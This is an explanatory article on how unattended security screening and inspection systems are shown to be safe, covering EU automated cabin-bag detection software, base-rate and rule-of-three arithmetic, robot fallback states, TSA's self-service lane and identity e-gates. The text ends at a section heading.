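# Autonomous inspection robots and AI agents in routine security screening: how they are shown to be safe without a human present

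## What it means to screen or inspect without a human present

In unattended screening and inspection, software or robots check people, bags, vehicles or places without a human screener or inspector present. Airports use it on cabin bags, border agencies on passports, schools on camera feeds, and nuclear operators in rooms where radiation limits human visits. Screening covers everyone and everything that passes through, and nearly all of it is harmless. Inspection robots check places on rounds that usually find nothing. The safety of these systems has to be shown in a different way, because much of the older evidence of safety was that a trained person was there.

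### A bag, a traveller and a patrol

For decades, a screener looked at the X-ray image of every cabin bag and decided whether to let it through. European law now allows some bags that set off no alarm to reach the aircraft without anyone seeing their image. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) still requires a screener to view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. But where the airport uses explosive detection equipment, which raises its own alarm for explosive material, software may analyse the images instead, and a screener must resolve any alarm the software raises.

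Travellers at passport control used to hand their passports to an officer, who compared the photograph with the face and perhaps asked a question. At an automated gate, a camera and matching software make the comparison. An officer may watch several gates from a desk further away and step in when a match fails.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. In one scenario, a wheeled robot patrols a stretch of railway to look for landslips and overgrown vegetation. The robot must keep a safe distance from obstacles, avoid running down its battery and report what it finds to a central server. A track worker on foot could do all of that and also deal with a trespasser, which the workshop participants thought human-operated systems often do better than autonomous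 ones.

In each place, the person who spotted problems also settled doubtful cases and stopped the process when something went wrong. A designer who removes that person has to reassign those two duties as well.

### Four arrangements

Human absence comes in degrees. In the oldest arrangement, a human reviews every case, perhaps with software marking suspicious areas on the image. This is less cautious than it sounds, because people often miss things that rarely appear. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets became rare, searchers demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from clutter did not reliably change. In the literature the paper reviews, rarity alone raises miss rates from 10% to 30–40%, and professional screeners and radiologists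 show much the same pattern as novices. The average shift in how much evidence searchers demanded may be somewhat inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. In most of the experiments, targets appeared 2–5% of the time, far more often than real weapons appear in luggage.

As a partial remedy, many airports project pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real bags, so that screeners see threats more often and learn how well they are doing, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

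Under alarm-only viewing, a human sees only the cases that the software has flagged, and the rest pass unseen. *Smiths Detection launches automatic object recognition software* (Baker, 2023) notes that this is an old practice for hold baggage. Its use at passenger checkpoints is newer. A Chinese experiment gives an idea of what such software might miss. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a detection model on 33,819 bag images from airport checkpoints that more than 100 screeners had already assessed. An expert then judged whether the screeners and the model had been right. Of the 8,627 bags with contraband, the screeners had caught 90.3% and the model caught 96.1%.

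Alarm-only viewing would have cut the screeners' load to 13,240 images, about 39% of the total. But an item would then be caught only if both the model and the screener flagged it, and both had flagged only 7,448 of the 8,627, or 86%, which is worse than either alone. That estimate is probably slightly too low, because the screeners had judged the bags without seeing the model's alarms, and they may look harder at a bag they know has raised one. However, the model was weaker on rare contraband, which included knives and tools, and under alarm-only viewing no screener would check the images it failed to flag.

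In remote supervision, a person elsewhere receives information from the machine and has a means of stopping it. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a firefighting drone that flies a set route, finds fires with a thermal camera and sprays them without human help, while a ground station can start, stop or override the mission. A remote supervisor can prevent harm only if the link works, the screen reveals the problem and there is time to act. The workshop participants said reduced awareness of the situation was a difficulty, and they expected evidence that operators can intervene.

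In the remaining arrangement, nobody reviews the inspection until it is over. Another workshop scenario replaces the divers who examine pier poles with two underwater robots that have up to four hours of battery life. The robots navigate autonomously around the poles, photographing and pinching each one. Staff transfer the data only after the robots resurface, and software then generates a report from it. A delay of some hours does not matter for a pole that decays over years, but it would defeat the purpose of checking for guns at a school door.

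### Two kinds of safety and two kinds of error

Physical safety is freedom from injury caused by a machine's body or movement. A patrol robot that knocks over a child fails this test. Procedural safety is freedom from harm caused by what people and other systems do with a machine's output. Bag-screening software can cause this second kind of harm even though it has no body. A robot needs both kinds of safety, because it can avoid every pedestrian and still send armed guards after the wrong person.

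Procedural harm can start with a missed threat, which is a real weapon or fault that the system passes, or with a false alarm, which is a harmless case that it flags. Making a detector more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. A false alarm becomes clear when someone opens the bag, but a missed weapon usually goes unnoticed unless its owner uses it.

In New York City's 2024 trial of weapon scanners in the subway, police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, with 118 false positives, and found twelve knives and no guns, CBS News reported. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the four-sentence police statement omitted the length of each screening, the number of officers needed and the number of riders who refused. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public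 log of harm from AI. No machine physically hurt anyone in the trial, but the OECD's *AI Weapon Scanners in NYC Subway Yield False Positives* (2024) classed it as an incident because false alarms had led to unwarranted searches of 118 passengers.

### The base-rate sum

Suppose 1,000,000 people pass a checkpoint and 10 of them carry a weapon. The system flags 90% of real threats (its detection rate) and 2% of harmless people (its false alarm rate).

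| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a weapon | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not carrying one | about 20,000 | about 979,990 | 999,990 |

Nine of the roughly 20,000 alarms are therefore true, or about one in 2,200. Reading a 90% detection rate as a 90% chance that an alarm is real is an example of the base-rate fallacy, which is the neglect of how rare something is. An alarm makes a weapon 45 times more likely (90% divided by 2%), but the starting chance was one in 100,000, so a weapon is still very unlikely. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are armed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

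Improving detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real. A detector that caught every threat would give 10 true alarms alongside the same 20,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 2% to about nine in a million.

Ten in a million is a realistic figure for guns at American airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2025), which screens passengers there, reported 6,678 firearms among more than 904 million people in 2024, or 7.4 per million. That counts only the guns that screeners found. A much larger share of the New York scanners' alarms were correct, about one in eleven if each of the twelve knives set one off. This is probably because knives are far more common in a subway than guns are in an airport queue. If the same scanner were used to find something rarer, a much smaller share of its alarms would be correct.

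A system that combines many weak clues can still flag many innocent people when it screens a large population. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that tracks 1,000 indicators per person, such as places visited or payments made, each with a 0.5% chance of matching a suspicious pattern by accident. The system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. An innocent person matches five indicators by chance on average, and any 15 are enough for a flag, so about 0.0226% of innocent people are flagged, or some 226 in a city of a million. Far fewer would match 15 indicators chosen in advance. The calculation treats people as independent of one another, and Pollanen argues that shared events, such as a large gathering, would increase the number of false alerts.

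A person or system then has to confirm or dismiss each flagged case, a process called alarm resolution. At three minutes each, 20,000 alarms take 1,000 hours of labour. In computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack, and it defines a separate measure for alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. False alarms may also lead to missed threats if staff stop responding, but the evidence for this is mixed. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not, and some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied about equally at different false alarm rates.

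### The rule of three

False alarm rates are easy to measure because thousands of harmless people pass through a checkpoint, but detection rates are harder to measure because real weapons are rare. Testers therefore have to supply their own threats. At ten weapons per million people, a checkpoint would have to screen 30 million people to encounter 300 real weapons, and its operators would still not know about the ones it missed. New York's trial could provide almost no evidence about gun detection because, at the airport rate, 2,749 scans would be expected to include about 0.02 guns.

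Suppose testers carry 300 test weapons through a scanner and it flags every one. The scanner could still miss weapons in use. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of flagging all 300. The result is therefore good evidence against a miss rate above 1%, but weak evidence against a lower one. This is an example of the rule of three: after *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it as valid for *n* above 30.

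The limit is a pessimistic upper bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism, so multiplying the limits for the camera, the software and the radio link gives a number that means very little. The larger weakness is that the rule covers only threats like those in the test. Testing with 300 steel pistols in half-empty rucksacks doesn't show how the scanner handles a ceramic knife behind a laptop, and scanning the same pistol in the same bag 300 times is closer to one test than to 300.

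The rule applies to physical safety too. A robot that has finished 1,000 patrols without hurting anyone could still have an injury rate as high as three per 1,000 patrols. At ten patrols a day, that rate would mean about eleven injuries a year.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Testing alone leaves gaps, so engineers make it part of an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. The workshop participants wanted the assurance case to state its assumptions openly and to cover failures as well as normal operation.

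A system's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which someone has shown it to work. In the workshop's nuclear scenario, a small wheeled robot photographs a radioactive room, on the assumption that it has a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation stays stable once it is inside. If either assumption fails, the evidence that the robot works no longer applies, even though the robot is unchanged. Software also has an operating domain. Huang and colleagues observe that contraband models perform excellently only on images similar in quality to their training data, so switching to a new X-ray machine can put a proven model outside its domain.

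A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the system as it runs and acts when a safety rule is broken. The nuclear robot's monitor is a software agent that checks a list of safety properties and takes corrective action when one is violated. The robot's designers use formal methods, a form of mathematical proof, to verify the agent. This kind of monitor is best suited to physical safety, because it can check speed and distance. It cannot detect when the main system has missed a weapon, because it would have to be better than the main system at finding weapons.

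When the monitor intervenes or something breaks, the system enters its fallback state, in which it stops, closes the gate, or hands control to a human. Designers have to choose that state in advance, and the right choice depends on where the machine is.

### Failing open and failing closed

The obvious fallback for a ground robot is to stop, which is nearly always right in an empty yard. But during a fire, a heavy machine parked across the exit in a corridor is a new hazard, so it would be better for the robot to pull over to the wall first. A drone cannot just stop. The workshop's firefighting drone returns to its starting point or lands at once when its battery runs critically low, and the underwater robots rise to the surface if they have a low battery or a fault.

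A gate that fails open lets in everyone, including the person it was there to keep out, but one that fails closed may trap a crowd behind it. Building rules for rapid transit stations can require gates on escape routes to release towards the exit when the fire alarm sounds, the power fails or someone throws a manual switch. This puts the lives of the people inside ahead of security and leaves staff to guard the opening. Designers of unattended gates need another way to control who comes in while everyone else is getting out.

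Operators of screening software face the same choice, though it is less visible. If the software crashes, they can let bags through unseen, hold the belt, or send every image to human screeners. Using human screeners is the natural fallback, but it works only if the airport still has enough trained people on shift, and saving their labour was a main reason for buying the software. Holding the belt is disruptive, as it is even after a correct alarm. TSA (2025) said of checkpoints in Minnesota that when screeners find a gun, everything in that lane stops until police arrive.

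A crash is easy to notice, but software that keeps running after it has stopped detecting anything has failed open silently. Because real weapons are so rare, weeks could pass before anyone discovered a miss. False alarms can reveal this failure sooner. A checkpoint with 5,000 people a day and a 2% false alarm rate should see about 100 alarms daily, so a day with none is a reason to stop the line and find out why.

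## Software that clears cabin bags in Europe

Since 1 April 2023, a European Union rule has allowed cabin bags to reach the aircraft without anyone looking at their X-ray images. The software that replaces the screener at that step is called automated prohibited items detection (APID, or APIDS in the trade). By July 2026, two suppliers had passed the European laboratory test. Their passes are public, but the detection rates required and achieved are not.

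### How a bag goes through

A belt carries the bag in its tray into a computed tomography (CT) scanner. The scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer turns them into a three-dimensional image that a screener can rotate or view in slices. *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a 2024 report by the Swiss research centre CASRA for the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains how the scanner's class determines what passengers can leave in their bags. They must take out large electronics and liquids for a C1 scanner, but only liquids for a C2 scanner. They can leave both in for a C3 scanner.

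Two programs then analyse the image. The explosives detection system estimates what materials are in the bag, while the APID software searches for the shapes of prohibited objects such as guns and knives. The explosives system must also raise an alarm, rather than clear the bag, when an item inside prevents it from detecting explosives.

If neither program raises an alarm, the bag rolls on to its owner, and under alarm-only viewing no human has seen its image. If the APID software raises an alarm, the image appears on a screener's display with the suspicious area marked, and the screener either dismisses the alarm or has someone search the bag. The software and the scanner can come from different companies. SeeTrue (2026), an Israeli supplier, describes a version that processes another manufacturer's images on a computer at the airport and shows its alerts on the scanner's normal display.

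Alarm-only viewing is an old practice for hold baggage, where the software's task is easier. Passengers cannot reach their suitcases during the flight, so a gun or knife in the hold poses no threat on board, and the software only has to find working bombs. At the passenger checkpoint it also has to find weapons, so airports could not simply extend the practice to cabin bags.

### What the law changed

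European Commission Regulation 2023/566 changed the rules so that, where an airport uses explosives detection equipment, APID software can fully replace the screener's look at an image. Each image "shall be viewed by the screener or analysed by" the software. The published text does not require screeners to check a sample of the images that raised no alarm, but it refers to an unpublished decision that may add conditions.

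The software must be used with explosives detection equipment and does not count as a screening method by itself. A screener must also resolve every APID alarm to "reasonably ensure" that no prohibited article gets through. The same rules cover bags that airport staff carry into the secure area.

The regulation is stricter about explosives alarms than about alarms for knives or guns. A screener may be able to settle an APID alarm by studying the image, but an explosives alarm normally requires a second screening of the bag by another method. If an airport installed its explosives detection equipment before July 2023 and uses it without APID software, a screener may still settle an explosives alarm from the image when the object is clearly identifiable. Adding APID software to such a scanner allows the airport to leave most images unseen but ends this exception, so explosives alarms then normally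 require the second screening.

### How the software gets approved

The regulation provides for three APID standards, but their detailed requirements are in Commission Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005, which EASA's report lists as "non-published". The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body of 44 states, runs the laboratory tests against these standards. According to ECAC (2025), the performance requirements are confidential, and manufacturers must ask their national authority for access.

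A manufacturer applies to ECAC, whose management group assigns one of seven test centres, using rotation to keep the choice impartial. The manufacturer pays the centre and trains its staff to use the equipment, but may not be present during the test. The centre starts with a small trial to see whether a full test is worth the expense. If the system falls short, the manufacturer can withdraw, try once to improve it, or go ahead anyway to collect data for later. The centre then runs the main statistical test to determine whether the system meets the standard, and a further round to measure things the standard does not cover.

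Other countries check the centre's report before it is accepted. At least six members of the management group must endorse it, including three from countries whose test centres take part. If the system passes, all 44 states receive the results and ECAC adds the system to a public list. If it fails, the manufacturer receives a letter with the outcome and the public list does not change.

Each country's aviation security authority is responsible for approving equipment. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* therefore rules out the term "ECAC certification", which suppliers like to use for a pass, as SeeTrue did in January 2026. The European Commission grants an EU-wide approval mark, the EU Stamp, only to equipment that has gone through ECAC's process. Airports may install and use equipment while its stamp is pending.

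National authorities were the first to approve this software. In October 2024 the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator approved Smiths Detection's iCMORE software, after the research organisation TNO had tested it against EU Standard 1 and additional Dutch requirements (Passenger Terminal Today, *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*). SeeTrue's software received Dutch approval in April 2025 (SeeTrue, 2025), also after tests at TNO. In November 2025 Germany's Federal Police Technology Centre approved the Smiths software for one certified configuration of one scanner (Airport Technology, *German FPTC approves iCMORE APIDS*).

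SeeTrue's ECAC results came in January 2026 and Smiths Detection's in April. The 28 July list (ECAC, 2026) still included only those two suppliers, both at Standard 1. For older kinds of equipment, higher numbers have meant stricter standards, so Standard 1 is probably the least demanding of the three.

Each entry on the list in effect defines a narrow operating domain. ECAC specifies the scanner model, the algorithm version, the operating procedure and even the tray part numbers, and the result is valid only for that combination. Specifying the trays is sensible because a tray appears in every image the software analyses. However, ECAC tests APID software only in the laboratory, not at airports, where the bags are different and tired people have to resolve the alarms.

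### Which airports have stopped looking

Alarm-only viewing is legal and two products have passed the test for it, but it is hard to find out where it is used. SeeTrue says that unnamed airports using its certified algorithm this way have seen immediate gains in throughput. Smiths Detection announced that its ECAC result lets operators "bypass routine image review", but this does not show that any airport has done so.

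The largest named deployment is in Frankfurt. Bielby (2026) reported in January, in *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints*, that Fraport, the airport's operator, had put APID software on more than 50 Smiths scanners across all its terminals. Fraport and the German Federal Police had first tested the software at the airport for several months, and the police said the results played an important role in its approval. Germany therefore had evidence from live operation, which ECAC's laboratory process does not produce. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* gives no detection or false alarm rates from the trial.

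Fraport has not said whether Frankfurt's screeners still view every image, but they probably did when the software went live. Fraport's announcement says that the software helps staff evaluate X-ray images and that staff at the checkpoint make the final decisions. That would be true whether staff viewed every image with the alarms marked on it or, under alarm-only viewing, decided only on the bags the software flagged. But alarm-only viewing still seems to have been a goal less than three months before the launch. In November 2025, Smiths Detection described the German approval as a step towards "the ambition of alarm only viewing", according to ADS Group's *Smiths Detection's iCMORE APIDS is certified by German FPTC* (2025).

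Fraport also called its deployment a first in Europe, less than three weeks after SeeTrue had mentioned airports that were already clearing bags without a person looking at the images. Both statements could be true if SeeTrue's customers are outside Europe or if Fraport meant something narrower, such as a rollout across a whole airport. Passengers have no public register where they can check whether anyone will look at the image of their bag.

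### Better than a screener?

The argument for the software is that people are not very good at this job. In the literature Caruso and colleagues review, they miss 30–40% of rare targets, and fatigue may make them miss more. EU rules let screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis from the University of Basel, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. The limit is a precaution, and many airports would find longer sessions more practical.

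Public figures on the software's performance come mostly from the companies that sell it. CASRA interviewed several suppliers, and EASA's report summarises their answers. Suppliers reported detection rates above 80% for almost all kinds of item and often above 90%, with false alarm rates from nearly 0% to 10% and averages below 5%. Each supplier used its own set of prohibited items, so CASRA treats the figures as rough estimates and warns against comparing them. Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security* says that algorithms have outperformed image analysts in trials. This may well be right, but it is a seller's claim and means little without details of how the trials were designed. Schiphol has also taken part in an assessment of detection software that the security company Pangiam declared a success in 2023, according to Bielby's *Pangiam completes exploratory assessment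 of AI baggage inspection project with Schiphol* (2023).

Even with good numbers for both, comparing the software's detection rate with the screener's would be a mistake, because under alarm-only viewing both have to catch the item. Suppose the software flags 90% of prohibited items and screeners confirm 90% of its correct alarms. The second figure is roughly what Huang and colleagues' Chinese airport data imply, though those screeners had not seen the alarms. The share of items caught then depends on how good the screeners were to begin with:

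| Arrangement | If screeners find 65% unaided | If screeners find 90% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners view every image, no software | 65% | 90% |
| Screeners view every image, alarms marked | 87.5% | 90% |
| Alarm-only viewing | 81% | 81% |

The first column uses the middle of the miss rates for rare targets, and the second uses the screeners' result in the Chinese experiment. Alarm-only viewing catches far more than unaided screeners in one column and clearly less in the other. It saves labour, but in both columns it catches less than viewing every image with the alarms marked. The difference is 6.5 or 9 percentage points, which is the share of items that the software misses multiplied by the share of those that a screener would have found.

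Neither column is quite right. About a quarter of the bags in the Chinese experiment contained contraband, so the screeners probably did better than they would have if targets were rare. The screeners and the model also caught practically every item between them, which suggests that the count left out bags that both had wrongly passed. The first column is probably closer to the truth for guns, which are very rare, while the second may be closer for the small tools and blades that people forget to unpack. Alarm-only viewing could therefore improve the detection of guns while letting more everyday items through, provided the software finds rare items as well as common ones, which the Chinese model did not.

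The table is also based on the assumption that screeners look just as hard at an unmarked image when they know that software has already analysed it. If they look less carefully, less would be lost than the table suggests by no longer having them view every image. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) tracked screeners' eyes, with and without the software's help, to see how they searched each image and how long they looked at the threats. CASRA was still analysing the data when it announced the study in June 2025.

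Alarm-only viewing also changes the job of the screener who confirms alarms. At a 5% false alarm rate, a screener who used to view 200 harmless bags an hour would view about ten. Threats would make up a larger share of those images but would still be rare. If one bag in 100,000 contained a gun, about one in 5,600 flagged bags would. *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance* (Huegli, 2021), a study of airport screeners working with automated explosives alarms, describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which people who experience many false alarms begin to ignore them. The EU rule on explosives alarms offers some protection, because a second screening method does not depend on the screener's trust in the first. An APID alarm depends much more on the screener's judgement.

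That judgement also becomes harder to assess. Airports assess it with projected threats, and they need about 100 per screener for a reliable score. If 2% of images contain a projected threat, a screener reaches 100 in 25 hours at 200 images an hour, but needs 500 hours at ten images an hour. An airport could project threats much more often, but its screeners would then know that most of the threats they see are fake.

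### Should the thresholds be secret?

The argument for secrecy is that a detection standard also shows what the equipment is allowed to miss. An attacker who knew the required detection rate for each type of weapon could choose the type with the lowest rate. ECAC keeps some details even from manufacturers. After a test, the centre gives the manufacturer its provisional results only orally, using code names for the threats. Publishing only the passes has a similar rationale, because a list of failures could point to weaknesses in equipment that an airport is already using.

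But because of the secrecy, outsiders can check very little. "Meets Standard 1" could mean that the software finds 80% of prohibited items or 99%. If screeners confirm 90% of its correct alarms, as in the table above, alarm-only viewing would catch 72% of items at the lower rate and 89% at the higher. Outsiders also can't apply the rule of three, because they don't know the size of the test. The suppliers' own figures don't resolve this, because each supplier chose the items it was measured on.

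The system includes scrutiny that is independent of the companies. The test centres are public bodies or research organisations, several governments endorse each report, and 44 states receive the results of a successful test. But these governments also write the standards and approve the equipment, and nobody outside the system would be able to tell if the standards were too low.

The list of test items and the detection rate for each type should stay confidential. It is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from the overall false alarm rate, the number of bags in the test, or a statement that screeners did worse on the same test. The statement about screeners would be the most useful to the public, since the software is usually justified on the grounds that it does better than people. The authorities could publish it without revealing any thresholds.

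### Updates and new threats

APID software changes much faster than scanners do, and approval of one version is little evidence of how well the next will perform. ECAC therefore has a shorter test for new algorithms. When a scanner is fully tested, the test centre keeps the raw data from its scans. If the manufacturer later changes only the detection software, the centre can run the new version on the stored data without scanning all the bags again. A change that does not affect detection, such as a new battery or computer, needs an even simpler review.

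In ECAC's April 2026 list, the Smiths entry had one algorithm version and three types of tray. By the end of July, it had two algorithm versions, six types of tray and a second scanner model. Each approved version has its own number, so software that kept learning from the bags it scanned would soon differ from the version that passed.

Testing on stored data allows a fair comparison because the old and new versions analyse the same bags. But a manufacturer that learns from each debriefing and tries again could end up with software that works better on the stored bags than on real ones, although the code names for the threats make this harder. Stored scans also can't contain a threat that nobody had thought of when the centre made them. ECAC allows the shorter test only if the scanner and the testing method are both unchanged, so once it revises the method to include a new threat, the scanner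 needs a full test.

Nothing requires that test to happen soon. ECAC's results have no expiry date, and a system stays on the list until the standard it met becomes obsolete, which can take years. Under rules from 2011, the EU was to retire an older standard for explosives detection equipment in September 2020. It postponed the date by a year because of the pandemic, then let some airports keep the equipment until as late as March 2024, according to EASA's report. The European Commission can act faster against a particular product by suspending its EU Stamp without notice if the product appears not to meet its standard. It did so for one piece of security equipment in April 2024, in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/1177* (2024).

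Suspension deals with equipment that falls short of its standard, so it is less help when the equipment meets the standard but the threat is new. According to EASA's report, an AI model may raise no alarm for a threat it was never trained to identify. The supplier then has to collect examples, retrain the model and have it tested again. Human screeners can respond much sooner, because a supervisor can show them a picture of the new item at the start of a shift. Under alarm-only viewing, however, that briefing helps little, because screeners will see the item only if the software flags the bag for some other reason.

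The regulation still lets screeners view every image, so an airport that learns of a new threat could return to full viewing the same day. At the 5% false alarm rate, the screeners on shift would then have 20 times as many harmless images to view.

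## Self-service checkpoints in the US and passport gates in the UK

Self-service checkpoints and passport gates replace a meeting between the traveller and an officer, whereas the software at European airports took over work that most passengers never saw. In a lane that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested in Las Vegas, passengers scanned themselves and removed whatever had set off the alarm. At identity gates in Atlanta, Charlotte and Newark, and at passport gates across the UK, a camera compares the traveller's face with a photograph, and the gate opens if they match. Officers still work near all of these machines, so much of their safety depends on how many officers there are and what those officers can see.

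### The Las Vegas lane

In March 2024, TSA (2024) announced that some PreCheck members at Harry Reid International Airport could choose to screen themselves in a self-service lane. PreCheck members have passed a background check and go through lighter screening. According to Passenger Terminal Today, Vanderlande, a Dutch maker of baggage systems, built the lane from its own conveyor, a CT scanner for bags, a body scanner and automatic doors.

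A video screen shows the passenger what to do at each step. The passenger puts bags on the belt and walks into a portal, where the body scanner looks for objects under clothing. If the scanner raises an alarm, perhaps because of something left in a pocket, the entry door reopens so that the passenger can remove the item and try again. The exit doors open only after the passenger has passed the scan. A help button connects the passenger to a live officer. According to Passenger Self Service, three failed scans lead to a pat-down.

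The exit stays shut until the scan is clear, so a confused passenger holds up the lane but does not get through unscreened. TSA did not explain in its announcement what the doors do in a fire or a power cut, when someone may be standing between them.

In the self-service lane, the first alarm gives the passenger another attempt instead of bringing an officer, as it would in an ordinary lane. TSA hoped this would reduce pat-downs. It helps a passenger who forgot their keys, but it also gives another attempt to a passenger hiding a weapon. Suppose the scanner detects a hidden weapon 90% of the time, and an officer's pat-down always finds it. With one scan, the weapon gets through 10% of the time. With up to three scans, it gets through if any of them misses it. If the scans are independent, that happens 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Scans of the same object on the same body probably tend to succeed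 or fail together, which would lower the figure. But a passenger who has just learned what the machine detected can move the object before the next scan. An officer who looked at whatever the passenger had taken out would remove some of this added risk.

Some passengers at a self-service checkpoint would still need an officer to pat them down. In *Aviation Security*, Sherman (2023) gave Congress figures for TSA's standard body scanners on behalf of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. TSA found in 2022 that about 52% of passengers received a pat-down. After a software update in 2023, its preliminary figure for 20 selected airports was 25–27%, which would still mean about 39 pat-downs an hour in a lane that screened 150 people an hour. TSA also expected the update to remove the button officers press to enter a passenger's gender. A self-service scanner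 needs that change because no officer is there to press the button.

Passengers can't always clear their own alarms. Officers and advocacy groups told GAO that the standard scanners often raise alarms on turbans, heavy braids, prostheses and transgender passengers' bodies. Passengers can't remove a braid the way they can take a coin out of a pocket, and they should not have to unwind a turban. If the Las Vegas scanner has the same weakness, these passengers would probably fail three times in front of a queue and still need a pat-down. Disability groups also told GAO that wheelchair users sometimes wait a long time for an officer of the same gender to pat them down. That wait could get longer with fewer officers in the lane.

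### From seven officers to two

A checkpoint typically has five to seven officers, while the prototype was to have two, according to Connecticut Public's *TSA unveils a prototype self-service airport checkpoint security screening system* (2024). The lane saves labour partly because its conveyor system combines both stages of screening, so officers no longer have to carry trays or lead passengers away for a second check.

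Jeff Price, an aviation security expert, told the broadcaster that people who fly once a year would need someone to explain the process in person, and predicted that queues would "back up out the door". The trial could not test this properly because PreCheck members tend to know the routine. Even an excellent result in Las Vegas would be weak evidence of how well infrequent flyers would manage.

Price also worried that fewer officers would mean fewer people watching for suspicious behavior. This is harder to assess, because nobody knows how many threats officers notice this way, and a lane could lose that protection without any change in its measurements. Paul, in *TSA is testing a self-screening security checkpoint in Vegas*, also reports the criticism that such projects are simply ways to employ fewer people.

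According to Airport Industry-News, TSA had already tested the system in a laboratory by screening volunteers and their belongings under simulated airport conditions. In Las Vegas, TSA collected passengers' opinions and data on performance, design, cybersecurity and how people used the equipment. The trial could not have established a detection rate, because real weapons are too rare at an airport.

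The only public results are impressions. In mid-2024 Michele Tomerlin, who ran the programme at TSA, told Passenger Terminal Today that it was going to plan. Keith Jeffries, a former federal security director at Los Angeles airport who had moved to a company that installs screening equipment, was less sure. He said that the gain in speed was unclear, that some passengers had found the ordinary PreCheck lane faster, and that the self-service lane took up a lot of floor space. He thought this version was unlikely to become the norm soon.

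In April 2025, TSA (2025) described the lane as the first version it had assessed and said that a second, a small cabinet, was in early laboratory tests. TSA gave no figures for speed, alarms or pat-downs. It said it was also working on remote screening, in which officers at one airport review images from another. A human would still be involved, but from further away, and the checkpoint would depend on a network link.

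### Identity gates at American checkpoints

Passengers have to show who they are before they reach the scanners. At Norfolk, Virginia, a machine photographs the passenger and compares the picture with the photo on the ID, and an officer then verifies the match (TSA, 2024). According to TSA (2025), the newer gates compare face, document and boarding pass "without the need for a human operator".

The gates debuted in Atlanta in August 2025 through a partnership between TSA and CLEAR, a company that sells faster passage through airport queues. CLEAR paid for the equipment, but TSA still vets passengers and has the authority to open the gate. CLEAR says it sends only the data needed for the check and can neither see government watchlists nor override TSA, according to Biometric Update's *TSA ushers in automated security checkpoints with Clear biometric gate partnership*. Critics object that people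 who pay CLEAR get a faster federal security check.

TSA's own trial in Charlotte began in May 2026 with eight lanes for PreCheck members. The passenger inserts a driving licence, or places a passport or phone on a reader, and looks at a camera. The gate opens if the face matches the document, the ID is valid, and the passenger has a boarding pass and PreCheck status (Axios, *Self-service TSA ID checks underway at Charlotte airport*, 2026). In September the gates reached Newark. Cudahy (2026), in *TSA brings its new 'e-gates' to Newark*, reports that only United Airlines passengers enrolled in the Touchless ID programme could use them. These passengers show no document because the software compares their faces with passport photographs the government already holds.

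The gate checks only whether the passenger is the person named on the booking. Passengers and their bags go through the scanners afterwards, so an impostor who fooled the gate would still have to get a weapon past the rest of the checkpoint, although the screening is lighter for PreCheck members. The worse case is someone on a watchlist who travels as somebody else, because the vetting would have cleared the wrong person.

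TSA mostly describes what happens when a traveller's face matches. When it doesn't, an officer almost certainly checks the traveller's physical ID. Cudahy (2026), in *TSA trials new security 'e-gates' at major East Coast airport*, says that officers remain at the lanes to ensure only cleared passengers get past. TSA states on its Touchless ID page that even travellers who need no document at the gate must carry one and show it if an officer asks. Travellers may also refuse the photograph and have an officer check them instead.

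Cudahy, who tried the Charlotte gates, reports that TSA says it deletes photos within 24 hours of departure. According to TSA's Touchless ID page, the agency deletes them once it has verified the passenger's identity. Biometric Update reports an exception for limited testing at the CLEAR gates. The exception raises a privacy concern but is useful for safety, because TSA could not study its false matches without keeping some images.

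So far the time saved is about three seconds per passenger. TSA puts more weight on moving officers from the ID desk to other work, such as the bag checks and alarm responses mentioned in Charlotte Douglas International Airport's *e-Gates Equal = Faster Security*. A TSA spokesperson told Axios that no workers were losing their jobs. Some civil liberties advocates doubted that there was much benefit when they responded to *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by the Transportation Security Administration* (2025), a staff report from the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One of them, Cody Venzke, told The Record that the report notes little if any evidence that face recognition makes travel safer or more efficient. The Charlotte trial has since reported a small efficiency gain, but no measurement of safety.

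### How close a match is close enough

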